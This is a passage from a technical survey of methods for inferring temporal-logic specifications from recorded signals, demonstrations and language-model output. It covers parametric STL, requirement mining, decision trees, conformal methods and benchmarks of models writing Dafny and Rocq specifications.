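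More recordings of the same kind help only with the first problem, because they can raise the threshold to 29 but never lower it towards 20. Adding a 10 percent safety margin would also only raise it. The fit treats speeds as plain measurements, unlike methods meant to model why the driver chose them.

Examples of unacceptable driving can lower the threshold. Suppose the three numbers are the top speeds of three separate drives, and an inspector labels the drives at 24 and 27 as unacceptable. Any threshold from 18 to just under 24 separates the good drive from the bad ones. A program that maximizes the margin would choose 21, which is still slightly above the limit but much closer to it than 27.

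### Templates with several unknowns

*Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012) introduced a general version of this method called parametric STL. A person writes a template, which is an STL formula with blanks for thresholds and time limits. A program then finds the values that make the formula true of the recorded signals. Because the method doesn't need labelled bad signals, it looks for the tightest of these values.

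With two blanks, there may be no single tightest answer. Suppose the car brakes, and its speed is 27 m/s at first, 24 after one second and 18 after two. The template F[0,τ](speed ≤ p) means that the car gets down to speed p within τ seconds. Considering only the recorded moments, three pairs of values fit tightly:

- at most 27 m/s immediately
- at most 24 m/s within 1 second
- at most 18 m/s within 2 seconds

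None of these rules implies another, and the recording gives no reason to prefer one, so an engineer has to decide whether the time or the speed matters more.

Fitting values are easier to find when raising the number in a blank always makes the rule easier to satisfy, or always makes it harder. One test then settles many cases. If "at most 24 within 1 second" holds, so does every rule with a higher speed or a longer time. The program can repeat such tests to narrow down the boundary between values that fit and values that don't.

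Asarin and colleagues tried fitting a template with three blanks, which requires a signal to return below a threshold after a disturbance and stay there for a while. An exact calculation took 84 seconds for a signal with 16 sample points and did not finish within ten minutes for one with 32. The search for the boundary worked with 1,024 points but gave an approximate answer.

They also question whether the tightest values are the right ones. They write that one could argue it is safer to choose values well inside the fitting range, because the signals then satisfy the rule more robustly. Tighter values reduce this robustness, and they suggest that the program should show the user the trade-offs. That seems sensible, since the three speeds fit a limit of 27 and a limit of 30 equally well.

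A template already contains much of the specification. Whoever wrote G(speed ≤ p) decided that speed matters, that it should have an upper limit, and that the limit applies at every moment, so the program only supplies the value of p.

### The requirement-mining loop

A fixed set of recordings may simply not include the most extreme thing a system can do. Jin and colleagues, who worked at two Californian universities and at Toyota, dealt with this by using a simulator to produce new signals. Their method needs a template and a simulator, but no labels:

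1. Fit the template tightly to the simulated signals so far.
2. Search the simulator for inputs that make the system violate the fitted rule.
3. If the search finds a violation, add that signal to the collection and go back to step 1.
4. If it doesn't, stop and report the rule.

Robustness guides the search in step 2. A run that satisfies the rule by 3 is closer to a violation than one that satisfies it by 12, so the search tries inputs similar to the first run's.

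Jin and colleagues first tested the loop on a simple model of a car with an automatic transmission.

| Template | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed and engine speed always stay below some limits | 155 mph and 4,858 rpm |
| The car can't reach 100 mph within some time while the engine stays below some speed, fitting the time first | 12.2 seconds, with the engine below 4,997 rpm |
| The same template, fitting the engine speed first | About 50 seconds, with the engine below 3,278 rpm |
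| After shifting into second gear, the car stays in it for some minimum time | 1.79 seconds with one search program, about 0.1 with another |

The first row shows the difference between a mined rule and a requirement. In the example, the engineers want the car never to exceed 120 mph or 4,500 rpm. Simulation shows that the design violates this requirement, and the loop then works out what the design does satisfy. This is useful because it shows how far the design misses its target. But the loop couldn't have found the 120 mph limit by itself, since nothing in the simulator corresponds to it.

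The last row shows that a rule can be false even when the search finds no violation. The first search program found no stay in second gear shorter than 1.79 seconds, although the model could leave that gear after about a tenth of a second. Gears are hard for this kind of search because they change in whole steps, so small changes to the inputs usually don't change the robustness. No algorithm can decide for every system of this kind whether a violation exists. Jin and colleagues argue that a rule is probably close to the truth if thousands of simulations don't violate it, which is reasonable for ordinary design work but isn't a proof.

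They then applied the loop to an industrial model of an experimental diesel engine controller, with more than 4,000 components. They used the first template to find the highest pressure in the intake manifold, which feeds air to the cylinders, after a sudden change in fuel. The search refuted seven candidate limits and failed to refute the eighth, after 7,000 simulations over 13 hours.

The second template concerned how the pressure settles. If x is the difference between the pressure and its target, the template is:

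G[τ,∞)(|x| < π)

The formula means that the error stays below π from time τ onwards. The designers cared more about settling quickly than about the exact error, as long as the error was within 10 percent of the signal's amplitude. So the loop fitted τ first.

After four rounds, τ had moved almost to the end of the simulation, and the error was still above the tolerance. The pressure never settled because the search had found an input that made it keep oscillating. The designers had not expected this and confirmed that it was a real bug, which Jin and colleagues traced to a wrong value in a lookup table.

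The engineers learned about the bug because the fitted rule was absurd. It had the engine's pressure settling only when the recording stopped, and they knew the pressure should settle soon after a change. A program that automatically adopted each mined rule as the specification would have relaxed the requirement until the faulty controller met it. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* describes formulas mined from simulations as "de facto" specifications, which an engineer can then refine into formal requirements. In the diesel case, the engineers rejected the formula and repaired the engine model.

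### Learning the form of the rule

Sometimes nobody knows which template to write. *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) reviews 15 procedures, some of which fill in a given template while others also learn the formula's structure. Those that learn the structure have many more formulas to choose from, and many of them narrow the choice using labelled examples of both good and bad signals.

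Decision trees are a popular method of this kind. *A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification using Signal Temporal Logic* (Bombara, Vasile and colleagues, 2016) starts with a list of very short templates, such as "the signal always stays below some value during some interval". The program fits each template to the labelled signals and picks the one that best separates good from bad. The fitted template splits the signals into two groups, and the program repeats the procedure within each group until nearly all the group's signals have the same label or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

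A finished tree translates directly into a formula. Suppose the first test for a set of car journeys is whether the speed always stays at or below 21 m/s, and the journeys that pass are all good. The program splits the rest by whether the gap to the car ahead always stays at or above 40 metres, and again those that pass are good. The formula joins the two routes to a "good" label:

G(speed ≤ 21) ∨ (¬G(speed ≤ 21) ∧ G(gap ≥ 40))

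The symbol ∨ means "or". The program learned from the labels that a large gap could make up for a high speed. This may be a sensible rule or an accident of which journeys were recorded.

Bombara and colleagues' program chooses one test at a time because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, so an early choice can turn out badly later. *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification* (Liang, Cardona and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the whole task as an optimization problem that determines the tree's structure and the classification of the signals together. This method also needs labels, such as whether a ship follows a safe route.

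Some methods need no labels because they assume that bad behavior is rare and looks different from normal behavior. Bartocci and colleagues describe one that searches for a formula that most signals satisfy by a small margin, and treats the others as anomalies. Specification mining relies on the same assumption. If nearly every driver on a road speeds, these methods could classify the drivers who keep to the limit as anomalies.

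### Neural and statistical methods

Recent work often learns the formula with the methods used to train neural networks, which adjust many numbers a little at a time to reduce an error. These methods are awkward to apply to logic because a formula contains either "always" or "eventually", with nothing in between. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) explains how a system called TLINet first represents this choice as a probability p, which training can adjust smoothly. A penalty of p(1 − p), which is largest at one half and zero at 0 and 1, pushes p towards a definite choice. Other adjustable numbers set the thresholds, the time windows, and which parts of the formula to keep.

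Like TLINet, the method in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) needs labelled examples of both good and bad signals. It labels each signal 1 if it shows the desired behavior and −1 if it doesn't. Multiplying the label by the signal's robustness gives a positive number when the formula classifies the signal correctly, and training adjusts the formula to make this number large.

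A formula learned this way may be easy to read and still make unreliable predictions, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that attaches a guarantee to each classification. The basic version works roughly like this:

1. Set aside some labelled signals that played no part in learning the formula, say 99 of them.
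2. For each one, calculate how badly its label fits its robustness, and sort the results from best to worst.
3. For a 90 percent guarantee, take the 90th result as the cut-off.
4. For a new signal, return every label that fits at least as well as the cut-off.

If the new signals come from the same source as the 99, the returned labels include the true one at least 90 percent of the time. The program may return both "good" and "bad" for a borderline signal, which usefully marks the label as uncertain.

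But new signals often come from a different source. Suppose 80 percent of the training drives were in cities and 20 percent on motorways, but the car's future drives will be split evenly between the two. Wang and colleagues correct for this mismatch by weighting the training signals. In this example, each city drive would count 0.625 times and each motorway drive 2.5 times. They estimate the weights from a small set of signals collected in the new conditions, and also use that set to adjust the formula.

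The correction assumes that every kind of signal that occurs in use had some chance of occurring in training, so the weights can't compensate if ambulances had no chance of appearing there. It also assumes that a given signal would get the same label in both settings. Wang and colleagues consider this natural because the labels depend only on whether a signal satisfies an STL specification. Somebody must therefore decide what counts as good behavior before the learning starts, either by writing a formula or by judging the signals.

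The data requirements of the main methods differ as follows:

| Method | What a person supplies | Are labelled bad signals needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric STL | A template and acceptable signals | No |
| Requirement-mining loop | A template and a simulator | No |
| Decision trees, one test at a time or optimized as a whole | A list of short templates and labelled signals | Yes |
| TLINet and the conformal methods built on it | Labelled signals | Yes |

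### What classification accuracy measures

Studies of labelled signals usually report the misclassification rate, the share of signals that the formula puts in the wrong class. Bombara and colleagues tested their trees on ship movements and on faults in a car's powertrain. In one case study, they report classification performance 20 times better than earlier published results, which would, for instance, reduce 20 errors in 100 signals to one. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) reports better accuracy than existing methods in two case studies of autonomous driving.

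These comparisons are good evidence about the learning programs, but the misclassification rate can mislead even for judging them, because it counts a missed danger and a false alarm equally. If only 1 percent of the signals are bad, the formula "true", which accepts every signal, is 99 percent accurate but detects no danger. Nesterini and colleagues' training data came from simulations and could be very unbalanced in this way.

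Researchers normally measure accuracy on held-out signals, which the program did not use for learning. This catches a formula that fits only its training examples. It doesn't show that the formula is the one people intended, because the held-out signals come from the same source as the training signals and have the same gaps.

Suppose the limit is 20 m/s, every recorded drive had a top speed of either 15 to 18 or 24 to 27, and an inspector has labelled all the drives correctly. Thresholds of 19, 20, 21 and 23 then classify every held-out drive perfectly, whether there are ten drives or ten thousand. The choice among them makes no difference for a person who drives at either 16 or 26. But if an engineer gives the threshold of 23 to a self-driving car that tries to arrive as early as possible, the car will drive at 23 whenever it can. It will then spend most of its time in the range where there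 were no recorded top speeds.

The formula may even concern the wrong quantity. If all the speeding drivers in the data also ran their engines fast, "the engine always stays below 4,000 rpm" could fit the data as well as a speed limit. A car in a higher gear could speed and still satisfy the formula. An engineer might notice this by looking at the formula, if people can read such formulas reliably.

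Held-out signals also share any mistakes in the labels. If the inspector believed the limit was 25, they would label the drives at 24 "good" in both the training and test sets. A formula that reproduced the mistake would score better than the correct one.

High accuracy is still useful when the aim is prediction. Nesterini and colleagues' formulas are meant to predict when a car is about to violate a safety property, using sensor data. The property is already known and the formula only has to give early warning, so its accuracy is close to what the user cares about. When the aim is to discover the property itself, low accuracy on reliable labels can show that a formula is wrong, but several candidates can have high accuracy. To choose between them, researchers need signals on which the candidates disagree. One drive at 22 m/s labeled "unacceptable" would rule out the threshold of 23, but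 another thousand drives at 16 or 26 could not.

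## Experiments in learning specifications from demonstrations

A demonstration shows what a person did and gives some evidence about what they chose not to do. Suppose someone teaches an office robot the way from the lab to the kitchen by steering it there. The direct route is 10 metres long and crosses a patch of epoxy flooring, but the person takes a 14-metre route around the patch. If they usually prefer short routes, there is probably something on the direct route that the robot should avoid.

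A learner needs bad examples to rule out specifications that are too weak, but these examples are scarce. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) points out that asking people to produce them on purpose can be unsafe, for instance if it means spilling a drink or crashing into obstacles. Shorter routes that the teacher passed up help, because they are probably bad examples and nobody had to perform them.

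The detour doesn't show why the person didn't take the direct route. The person could have been avoiding the epoxy, a colleague's desk or a door that sticks. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a way to rank such explanations by likelihood. The person may also not have known about the direct route, and so not have been avoiding anything. A program that learns from demonstrations therefore needs an assumption about how the person chose the route.

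### Comparing people with random behavior

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, compare the demonstrations with what a robot would do if it picked its actions at random. If the demonstrations satisfy a rule much more often than random behavior would, the person was probably following it. Let n be the number of demonstrations, a the share of them that satisfy the rule, and r the share of random runs that satisfy it. The rule's score is:

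n × [a ln(a/r) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − r))]

If every demonstration satisfies the rule, a is 1 and the score is simply n ln(1/r). For ten demonstrations, the scores come out as follows:

| Random runs that satisfy the rule | Score if all ten demonstrations satisfy it | Score if nine do |
|---|---|---|
| 100% ("anything is allowed") | 0 | Impossible |
| 50% | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 46 | 38 |

If the person cared only about the 50 percent rule, it would be very unlikely for all ten demonstrations to satisfy the 1 percent rule as well. Each demonstration that does so makes the stricter rule 50 times more probable relative to the looser one. The method also tolerates an occasional slip. In the last column, a strict rule that one demonstration breaks still scores far higher than a loose rule that all ten satisfy.

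The formula gives a rule and its opposite the same score. To break the tie, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that the demonstrator follows the rule at least as often as random behavior would. This assumption rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's porter who wants to prevent deliveries but mistakenly makes them.

They tested the method on a robot that moves around a grid of colored tiles. The robot already had the rule that it must reach a yellow charging tile and never touch red lava. Five demonstrations had to convey one more requirement: after stepping in blue water, the robot has to dry off on a brown tile before it charges. The program chose from 930 candidate formulas and found exactly this rule in about 95 seconds:

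H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown))

These operators refer to the past. H means "at every step so far", P means "at least once so far" and S means "since". In words, whenever the robot is on a yellow tile and has ever been on a blue one, it has stayed off blue since it was last on brown.

The same paper gives a reason to learn a rule instead of a reward function. In a simpler version of the task, without water, a reward function learned from the demonstrations led the robot safely to a charger. When the researchers removed one charging tile, the path with the highest total reward went through the lava. Enough reward elsewhere can outweigh a penalty for touching lava, but it can't override a rule that the robot must never touch it.

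Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if the same demonstrations satisfy several nested rules, each stricter than the last, the method scores the strictest one highest. "Do one of these five things exactly" would therefore have scored higher than the drying rule if it had been among the 930 candidates.

The score also provides little information about rare hazards. If 1 percent of random runs touch lava, ten lava-free demonstrations give "never touch lava" a score of 0.1. The rule would need about 690 such demonstrations to reach 6.9, the score an accidental pattern gets if it appears in all ten demonstrations and in half of random runs.

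Later work made the method faster and more general. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the length of a run, while the naïve version's grows exponentially. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) handles sets of candidate specifications that are infinite or too large to list by turning the problem into a series of easier ones, such as finding a small state machine that fits a set of example strings.

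### Comparing people with efficient behavior

Random behavior is an odd baseline for people. Someone with no rule about water would still walk to the charger fairly directly, so they would satisfy rules such as "never go back to a tile you have left" much more often than a robot moving at random. This would raise the rule's score, although the person was only being efficient.

Chou and colleagues instead compare the demonstrator with an efficient person. They assume that the demonstrator is trying to keep some cost low, such as distance or effort, while obeying an unknown formula. One of their examples is a robot barista that has to fill a cup, grasp it and deliver it. For this task, the search for a formula might go like this:

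1. The program proposes a short formula that fits the demonstrations, such as "eventually deliver the cup".
2. It looks for a cheaper way to satisfy that formula, and finds that delivering an empty cup takes less effort.
3. The demonstrator would presumably have done the cheaper thing if it were acceptable. The program therefore adds it to a list of bad examples and looks for a formula that forbids it.
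4. It repeats this until it finds no cheaper behavior that the formula allows.

This explains how the method can look for the shortest formula without ending up with "true". Under "true", which allows any behavior, doing nothing would usually take the least effort, so the demonstrator's effort is evidence against that formula.

Similar reasoning helps locate the boundaries of a forbidden region on the floor or in the air. If a path bends where a straight line would be more efficient, a constraint must be forcing it to bend there, so the region's boundary probably runs through the bend. Chou and colleagues express this with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard set of equations that hold at the best solution to a constrained problem.

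They prove that under mild assumptions the program returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if there is one. In tests on a seven-jointed robot arm and a quadrotor drone, the program did better than earlier methods that learn only from good examples. The guarantee covers only consistency with the demonstrations and the assumed costs, so if the teacher takes a detour for a reason those costs leave out, the program can infer a forbidden region where there is none.

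### Setting a dinner table

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, work with people in a real room. Their program builds each specification from three templates:

| Template | Formula | Example from the dinner table |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | G p | Keep your wrists away from the centerpiece |
| Completion | c ⇒ F q | If the meal needs a fork, put it in its place |
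| Ordering | c ⇒ (¬q₂ U q₁) | Place the large plate before the small one |

The program starts with a prior, which is the plausibility of each combination of clauses before any data, and updates it with each demonstration. Every extra clause doubles the weight of a demonstration that satisfies the whole formula, so ten such demonstrations multiply the formula's weight by 1,024 for each extra clause. This doubling amounts to assuming that random behavior would satisfy each clause half the time, so the program doesn't need a model of the surroundings. Shah and colleagues also tried a scoring rule without this bonus, and it tended to favor simple, uninformative formulas.

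Six people set the table 71 times while a motion-capture system tracked their wrists and eight pieces of tableware. The true specification, which the researchers had defined themselves, required people to avoid the centerpiece, place whichever pieces the meal called for, and put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With one prior, the true specification was always among the program's five most probable candidates.

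With another prior, which favored long sequences, the program's best answer after all 71 demonstrations included an extra rule that the fork must go down before the spoon. All but four of the demonstrations followed this rule, though nobody had asked for it. Shah and colleagues point out that such extra rules do not lead to incorrect behavior. This is true for a robot that sets the table, since putting the fork down first is fine. But a verifier using the learned specification would reject a robot that put the spoon down first, so the specification is too strong.

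The paper reports more than 90 percent similarity between learned and true specifications, where similarity is the number of clauses the two share divided by the number that appear in either. The true dinner-table specification has 12 clauses (one for the centerpiece, eight for the pieces and three for the order). A formula with all 12 and the rule about the fork would be 12/13, or 92 percent, similar, but could still reject a correctly set table.

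### What the demonstrator was trying to do

A person can follow a rule as well as possible and still break it at times. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) allows for partial success with a measure called violation cost, the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted from a run for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for somewhat less. If a robot should always stay within wifi range and leaves it for two steps out of ten, the violation cost is a little under 2.

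A formula explains the demonstrations well if their violation cost is much lower than that of random behavior. The program weighs this against the formula's complexity, measured by its number of symbols. It discards any formula that another from the same run beats on both counts, and leaves the choice among the rest to the system's designer. It searches for formulas with genetic programming, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidates.

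Kasenberg and Scheutz tried learning specifications from demonstrations in two very small simulated worlds. In one, the demonstrator wants to be in a good state all the time, but attempts to reach it succeed only 1 percent of the time. The demonstrator reached it in only one of three demonstrations. When the program used only what happened, most of its 20 runs returned "always false", a formula that no behavior can satisfy. When it also used the demonstrator's choice of actions, all 20 runs found the true formula. When luck affects the result of a task, then, a log of outcomes is a poor substitute for a log of what the person tried to do.

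The other world has a vacuum cleaner with a small battery. Its true specification was roughly to keep vacuuming until the room is clean:

G((X vacuum) U roomClean)

The program never returned this formula. It always returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is clean again and again". Each run that took account of actions lasted about nine hours. Kasenberg and Scheutz say "the room is always clean" is arguably the better description, because it is simpler and leads to the same behavior. That is fair in a world where vacuuming is the only way to remove dirt. If the robot could also keep a room clean by locking people out, the difference between the formulas would matter.

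### Formulas that the user writes

*Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) describes a method in which the user writes the STL formulas and the program learns a reward function. The method is easy to mistake for one that infers specifications. Fahim and colleagues, for instance, cite the paper when introducing the problem of inferring temporal logic from observations.

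For a robot that crosses a grid, the user writes formulas specifying that it must always stay at least one square from any obstacle, should eventually reach the goal, and should get there quickly. The program ranks the demonstrations by their robustness for these formulas. It gives some reward to every step of a good demonstration. If a demonstration breaks a safety rule, the program penalizes only the steps that broke it, so it can still use imperfect demonstrations. A robot then learns to act from the combined rewards.

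On a grid of 5 by 5 squares, Puranic and colleagues' program needed three demonstrations, one of them bad, while a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning needed 70 good ones. On a larger task, the program needed five and the standard method needed 800. But the user gave the program written rules, while the standard method had to work out the same information from examples. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a few written rules can replace many demonstrations than that people can do without written rules by giving demonstrations.

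*Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* (2024) infers an STL formula from an expert's demonstrations. It gets its bad examples from a generative adversarial network, in which two programs train against each other. One searches for a formula that separates the expert's runs from a simulated robot's, while the other trains the robot to satisfy that formula. As the robot improves, the first program has to find formulas that draw finer distinctions. However, the robot's runs count as bad only because the expert didn't produce them, so if the robot finds a different but equally acceptable way to do the task, training may lead to a formula that excludes it.

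### Learning around a written safety rule

In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025), an engineer writes the safety rules in LTL and a program learns the rest of the task from demonstrations. The program first builds a tree with a branch for each demonstration. It then merges states that have similar continuations, much as Ammons and colleagues' miner did with program traces. This produces a state machine with a probability on each transition, and Watanabe and colleagues treat the more probable paths as the ones the demonstrator prefers.

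Merging can remove a safety rule. Watanabe and colleagues reused the five demonstrations with the lava and the water. The program learned that a wet robot has to dry off before charging when they set it to merge cautiously, but when they set it to merge aggressively, the only requirement left was to reach the charger. How to choose this setting is an open problem.

Their remedy is to label each state with its position in the safety rule (for example, "wet" or "dry") and merge only states with the same label. They prove that the learned state machine then never accepts an unsafe run, whatever the setting. Learning first and deleting the unsafe paths afterwards is simpler and just as safe, but it distorts the probabilities, and it produced a machine with 13 states, most of them copied from the safety rule.

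The written rule for this test prohibited lava and required a wet robot to visit the drying tile, or wait ten steps, before it charged. It therefore contained nearly everything that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had set out to learn from the same five demonstrations. The experiment shows that learning can leave a known safety rule intact, but it doesn't address how to find a safety rule that nobody has written, which would be harder and more useful.

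### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Most of these methods tolerate some imperfection in the demonstrations, but they differ in what they allow. Chou and colleagues allow inefficient demonstrations, provided that each one satisfies the true formula. Watanabe and colleagues assume that no demonstration breaks the safety rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues allow violations, and their score works well when these are rare and have nothing in common.

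Consistent mistakes, however, can change the inferred specification. If the person had charged the robot while it was wet in all five demonstrations, the drying rule would have dropped out, and "charge while wet at least once" would have been a serious candidate. The score measures only how regularly people do something, so it can't be used to distinguish such mistakes from intentions, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's forgetful porter.

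A program that allows a few violations can mistake a common habit for a rule, which may be what happened with the fork and the spoon. A stricter program would have dropped the rule about the fork after the first person broke it, but it would also have dropped the rule about the centerpiece if someone's sleeve had brushed the centerpiece once. The data contain only the frequencies, so somebody has to say which violations were errors. Puranic and colleagues' program can identify bad demonstrations because the user has already written down what makes them bad.

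Sometimes the person does everything right and the recording is wrong. Fahim and colleagues' method for faulty sensor data, which lets each recorded trace stand for several similar ones, has had a small test. They took ten cases with a known formula, generated good and bad traces from it, and corrupted some entries. One formula described an air conditioner that must be on one step after the room is both hot and occupied:

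G((hot ∧ occupied) ⇒ X AC)

In three of the four cases that used this formula, the program returned G(AC ⇒ occupied), meaning that the air conditioner runs only when someone is in the room. This reverses the direction of the rule and leaves out the temperature. An air conditioner that never switches on satisfies the returned formula, for the same reason that the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification.

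Fahim and colleagues did not recover the exact formula in any of the ten cases. They call their results preliminary and say the learned formulas are closer to the correct ones than those of an earlier method. The learned formulas do seem closer in most cases, although the researchers have not yet chosen a way to measure how close a formula is.

### The vocabulary comes first

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what a formula could mention. The grid robot could sense four colors. Shah and colleagues gave their program a list of statements about the table, a way to tell from the motion-capture data when each was true, and a list of which statements might describe things to avoid and which might describe steps to complete. Chou and colleagues fixed less in advance, since their program learns where the relevant regions are, but it must be told how many there are and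 what kinds of shape they can have.

Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable because the number of candidates grows very quickly. Eight pieces of tableware can be placed in 40,320 orders, and twelve pieces in 479 million. But the list also limits which aspects of the task the program can learn rules about. If the grid robot had been unable to sense water, no candidate formula could have expressed the drying rule. The demonstrations would have included unexplained visits to brown tiles, and the program would have returned whichever remaining formula scored best. The dinner-table program had no statement about whether a knife points at a child, so it could not have learned a rule about that, however many demonstrations it was given.

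The specification a method learns can depend heavily on which statements it has to include. Fahim and colleagues let users of their program require certain statements to appear in the answer, and they added the same option to the earlier method for comparison. In one of the air-conditioning cases, the earlier method had returned "the AC is off now and will come on at some point". When required to mention both the air conditioner and the occupants, it returned the same formula as the newer program, G(AC ⇒ occupied).

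The choice of operators also affects what is learned. Watanabe and colleagues' state machines can express "next", which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' candidates could not use. From the same five demonstrations, the cautious version of Watanabe and colleagues' program learned that the robot must reach the charger exactly one step after it leaves the drying tile, because every demonstration that included the drying tile happened to end that way. If the teacher didn't intend this rule, Watanabe and colleagues suggest adding more demonstrations, but someone has to notice the rule first.

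It is fairly easy to tell whether a statement about tableware is true. For example, "the fork is in place" means that the fork's position is within some tolerance. A program that learned rules for a chatbot from good conversations would need a statement such as "this reply gives harmful advice" and a reliable way to tell when it is true. Dalrymple and colleagues' discussion of that requirement suggests that most of the difficulty would be in supplying this statement, and that the logical formula around it could simply be "never".

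### Tests with a known answer

Researchers usually test these programs on tasks whose true specification they already have, so that they can compare it with the learned one.

| Experiment | Demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, drying rule | 5 runs in a grid | Exact rule found |
| Shah and colleagues, dinner table | 71 by six people | True rule in the top five with one prior; an extra rule with another |
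| Kasenberg and Scheutz, vacuum cleaner | 3 identical runs by a program | True formula never found |
| Watanabe and colleagues, underwater robot | 1,000 traces generated from the true rule | Correct structure, with probabilities within 0.02 |
| Fahim and colleagues, corrupted traces | Traces generated from seven known formulas, in ten cases | Exact formula never found |

A failure in such a test is informative because the program missed a rule simple enough for a researcher to write down. A success is harder to interpret because the researchers chose a vocabulary in which they could state the rule, and in several cases they generated the demonstrations from that rule. These methods are meant for people who can't write the rule themselves and may not know which statements it should contain. Even in the dinner table experiment, the clauses about order were probably easy to learn, since plates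 and a bowl that stack can hardly be put down in any other order.

Shah and colleagues also tested the program against a person's judgment instead of a formula they already had. They simulated 24 air-combat training missions, and an expert acting as mission commander judged whether each had met three objectives. The program learned from 18 missions at a time and predicted the commander's verdict on the other six. With the better prior, its F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, were 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 on the three objectives. Neural networks trained on the same data scored between 0.48 and 0.53, mostly because they predicted the more common verdict every time. These figures are rough because there were so few missions.

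One objective, to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft, was an easy case because "friendly losses are below 25 percent" was already on the list of statements. When Shah and colleagues trained the program on all 24 missions, its formula for this objective included that statement and agreed closely with the commander, scoring 0.96. But the formula also required shooting down 75 percent of the enemy's aircraft and releasing weapons, because successful missions had usually involved both. If a commander called off a mission and brought every aircraft home, it would count as a failure to limit losses under this formula.

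## Tests of language models that write specifications

A language model can write a specification from an ordinary English request, so nobody has to record demonstrations or list in advance the statements a formula may contain. For example, if someone asks for the elements that two lists have in common, a model can write a Dafny contract. Checking whether the contract matches the request is much harder.

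### Grading without access to the intent

Only the user knows which behaviors a request is meant to allow, so no program can check a translation against them directly, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore grade specifications against something that stands in for the user:

| Stand-in | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| A specification written by an expert | The expert may be wrong, and proving two specifications equivalent is hard |
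| Tests with known answers | They cover only some behaviors |
| A program that should meet the specification | The program may have bugs, and a very weak specification also passes |
| Another language model | It may misread the request in the same way |

Lahiri recommends grading specifications with tests that each pair an input with a correct output, which can be done before the program is written. A specification that rejects any of these outputs is too strong. To check whether it is too weak, the grader alters the correct outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects.

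GPT-4's contract for finding the common elements of two lists illustrates the method. Experts had labelled the contract "strong", but returning an empty list satisfies it even when the inputs are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], whose common elements are [2, 3].

| Output | Original contract | Repaired with "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| [2, 3, 4] | Rejects | Rejects |
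| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |

The original contract catches two of these four wrong outputs, but it would have had a perfect score if the grader had tried only the first two. Lahiri therefore wants the alterations to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems actually make. Across the whole collection, the automated measures also revealed three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human reviewers had missed.

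Madeline Endres, Lahiri and colleagues had language models write postconditions, which are conditions on a function's result, from English descriptions. They tested the postconditions on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. The postconditions caught about one bug in eight, including some that Daikon had missed. The developers' repairs show what they wanted the code to do, so this result depends less than most on a researcher's idea of a correct answer. One in eight is a low rate for a complete specification, but a postcondition can be useful even if it states only one true requirement. The experiment dates from the time of GPT-4, and newer models would probably catch more.

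### When a failed proof counts as a wrong specification

Some specifications are purely logical statements that a computer can't run on a test. Someone has to prove that they accept a given output. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, gave this job to a language model as well. Their method, COINS, uses 164 short programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark and the proof assistant Rocq. Each model received an English description and a correct program, and wrote a specification, which then had to pass three stages:

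1. Rocq compiles it.
2. A second model, the prover, proves that it accepts the correct output in every test. There are about 756 tests per problem.
3. The prover tries to prove that it accepts any of ten wrong outputs. If a proof succeeds, the specification is too weak and fails.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the prover in the main results.

| Who wrote the specifications | Compiled | Passed all stages |
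|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.05% | 28.05% |
| GPT-5 | 67.07% | 15.24% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.76% | 14.63% |
| GPT-4o | 14.63% | 4.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.51% | 1.83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.93% | 1.22% |

These scores are better than they look, because human experts also scored low. Experts wrote and cross-checked a specification for each of the 164 problems, and the same prover could confirm only 30.49 percent of them on all the positive tests, though it could confirm 75.61 percent on the first test. Most of the experts' failures therefore probably occurred because the prover couldn't find a proof, and a model that wrote specifications as well as the experts would have scored about 30 percent.

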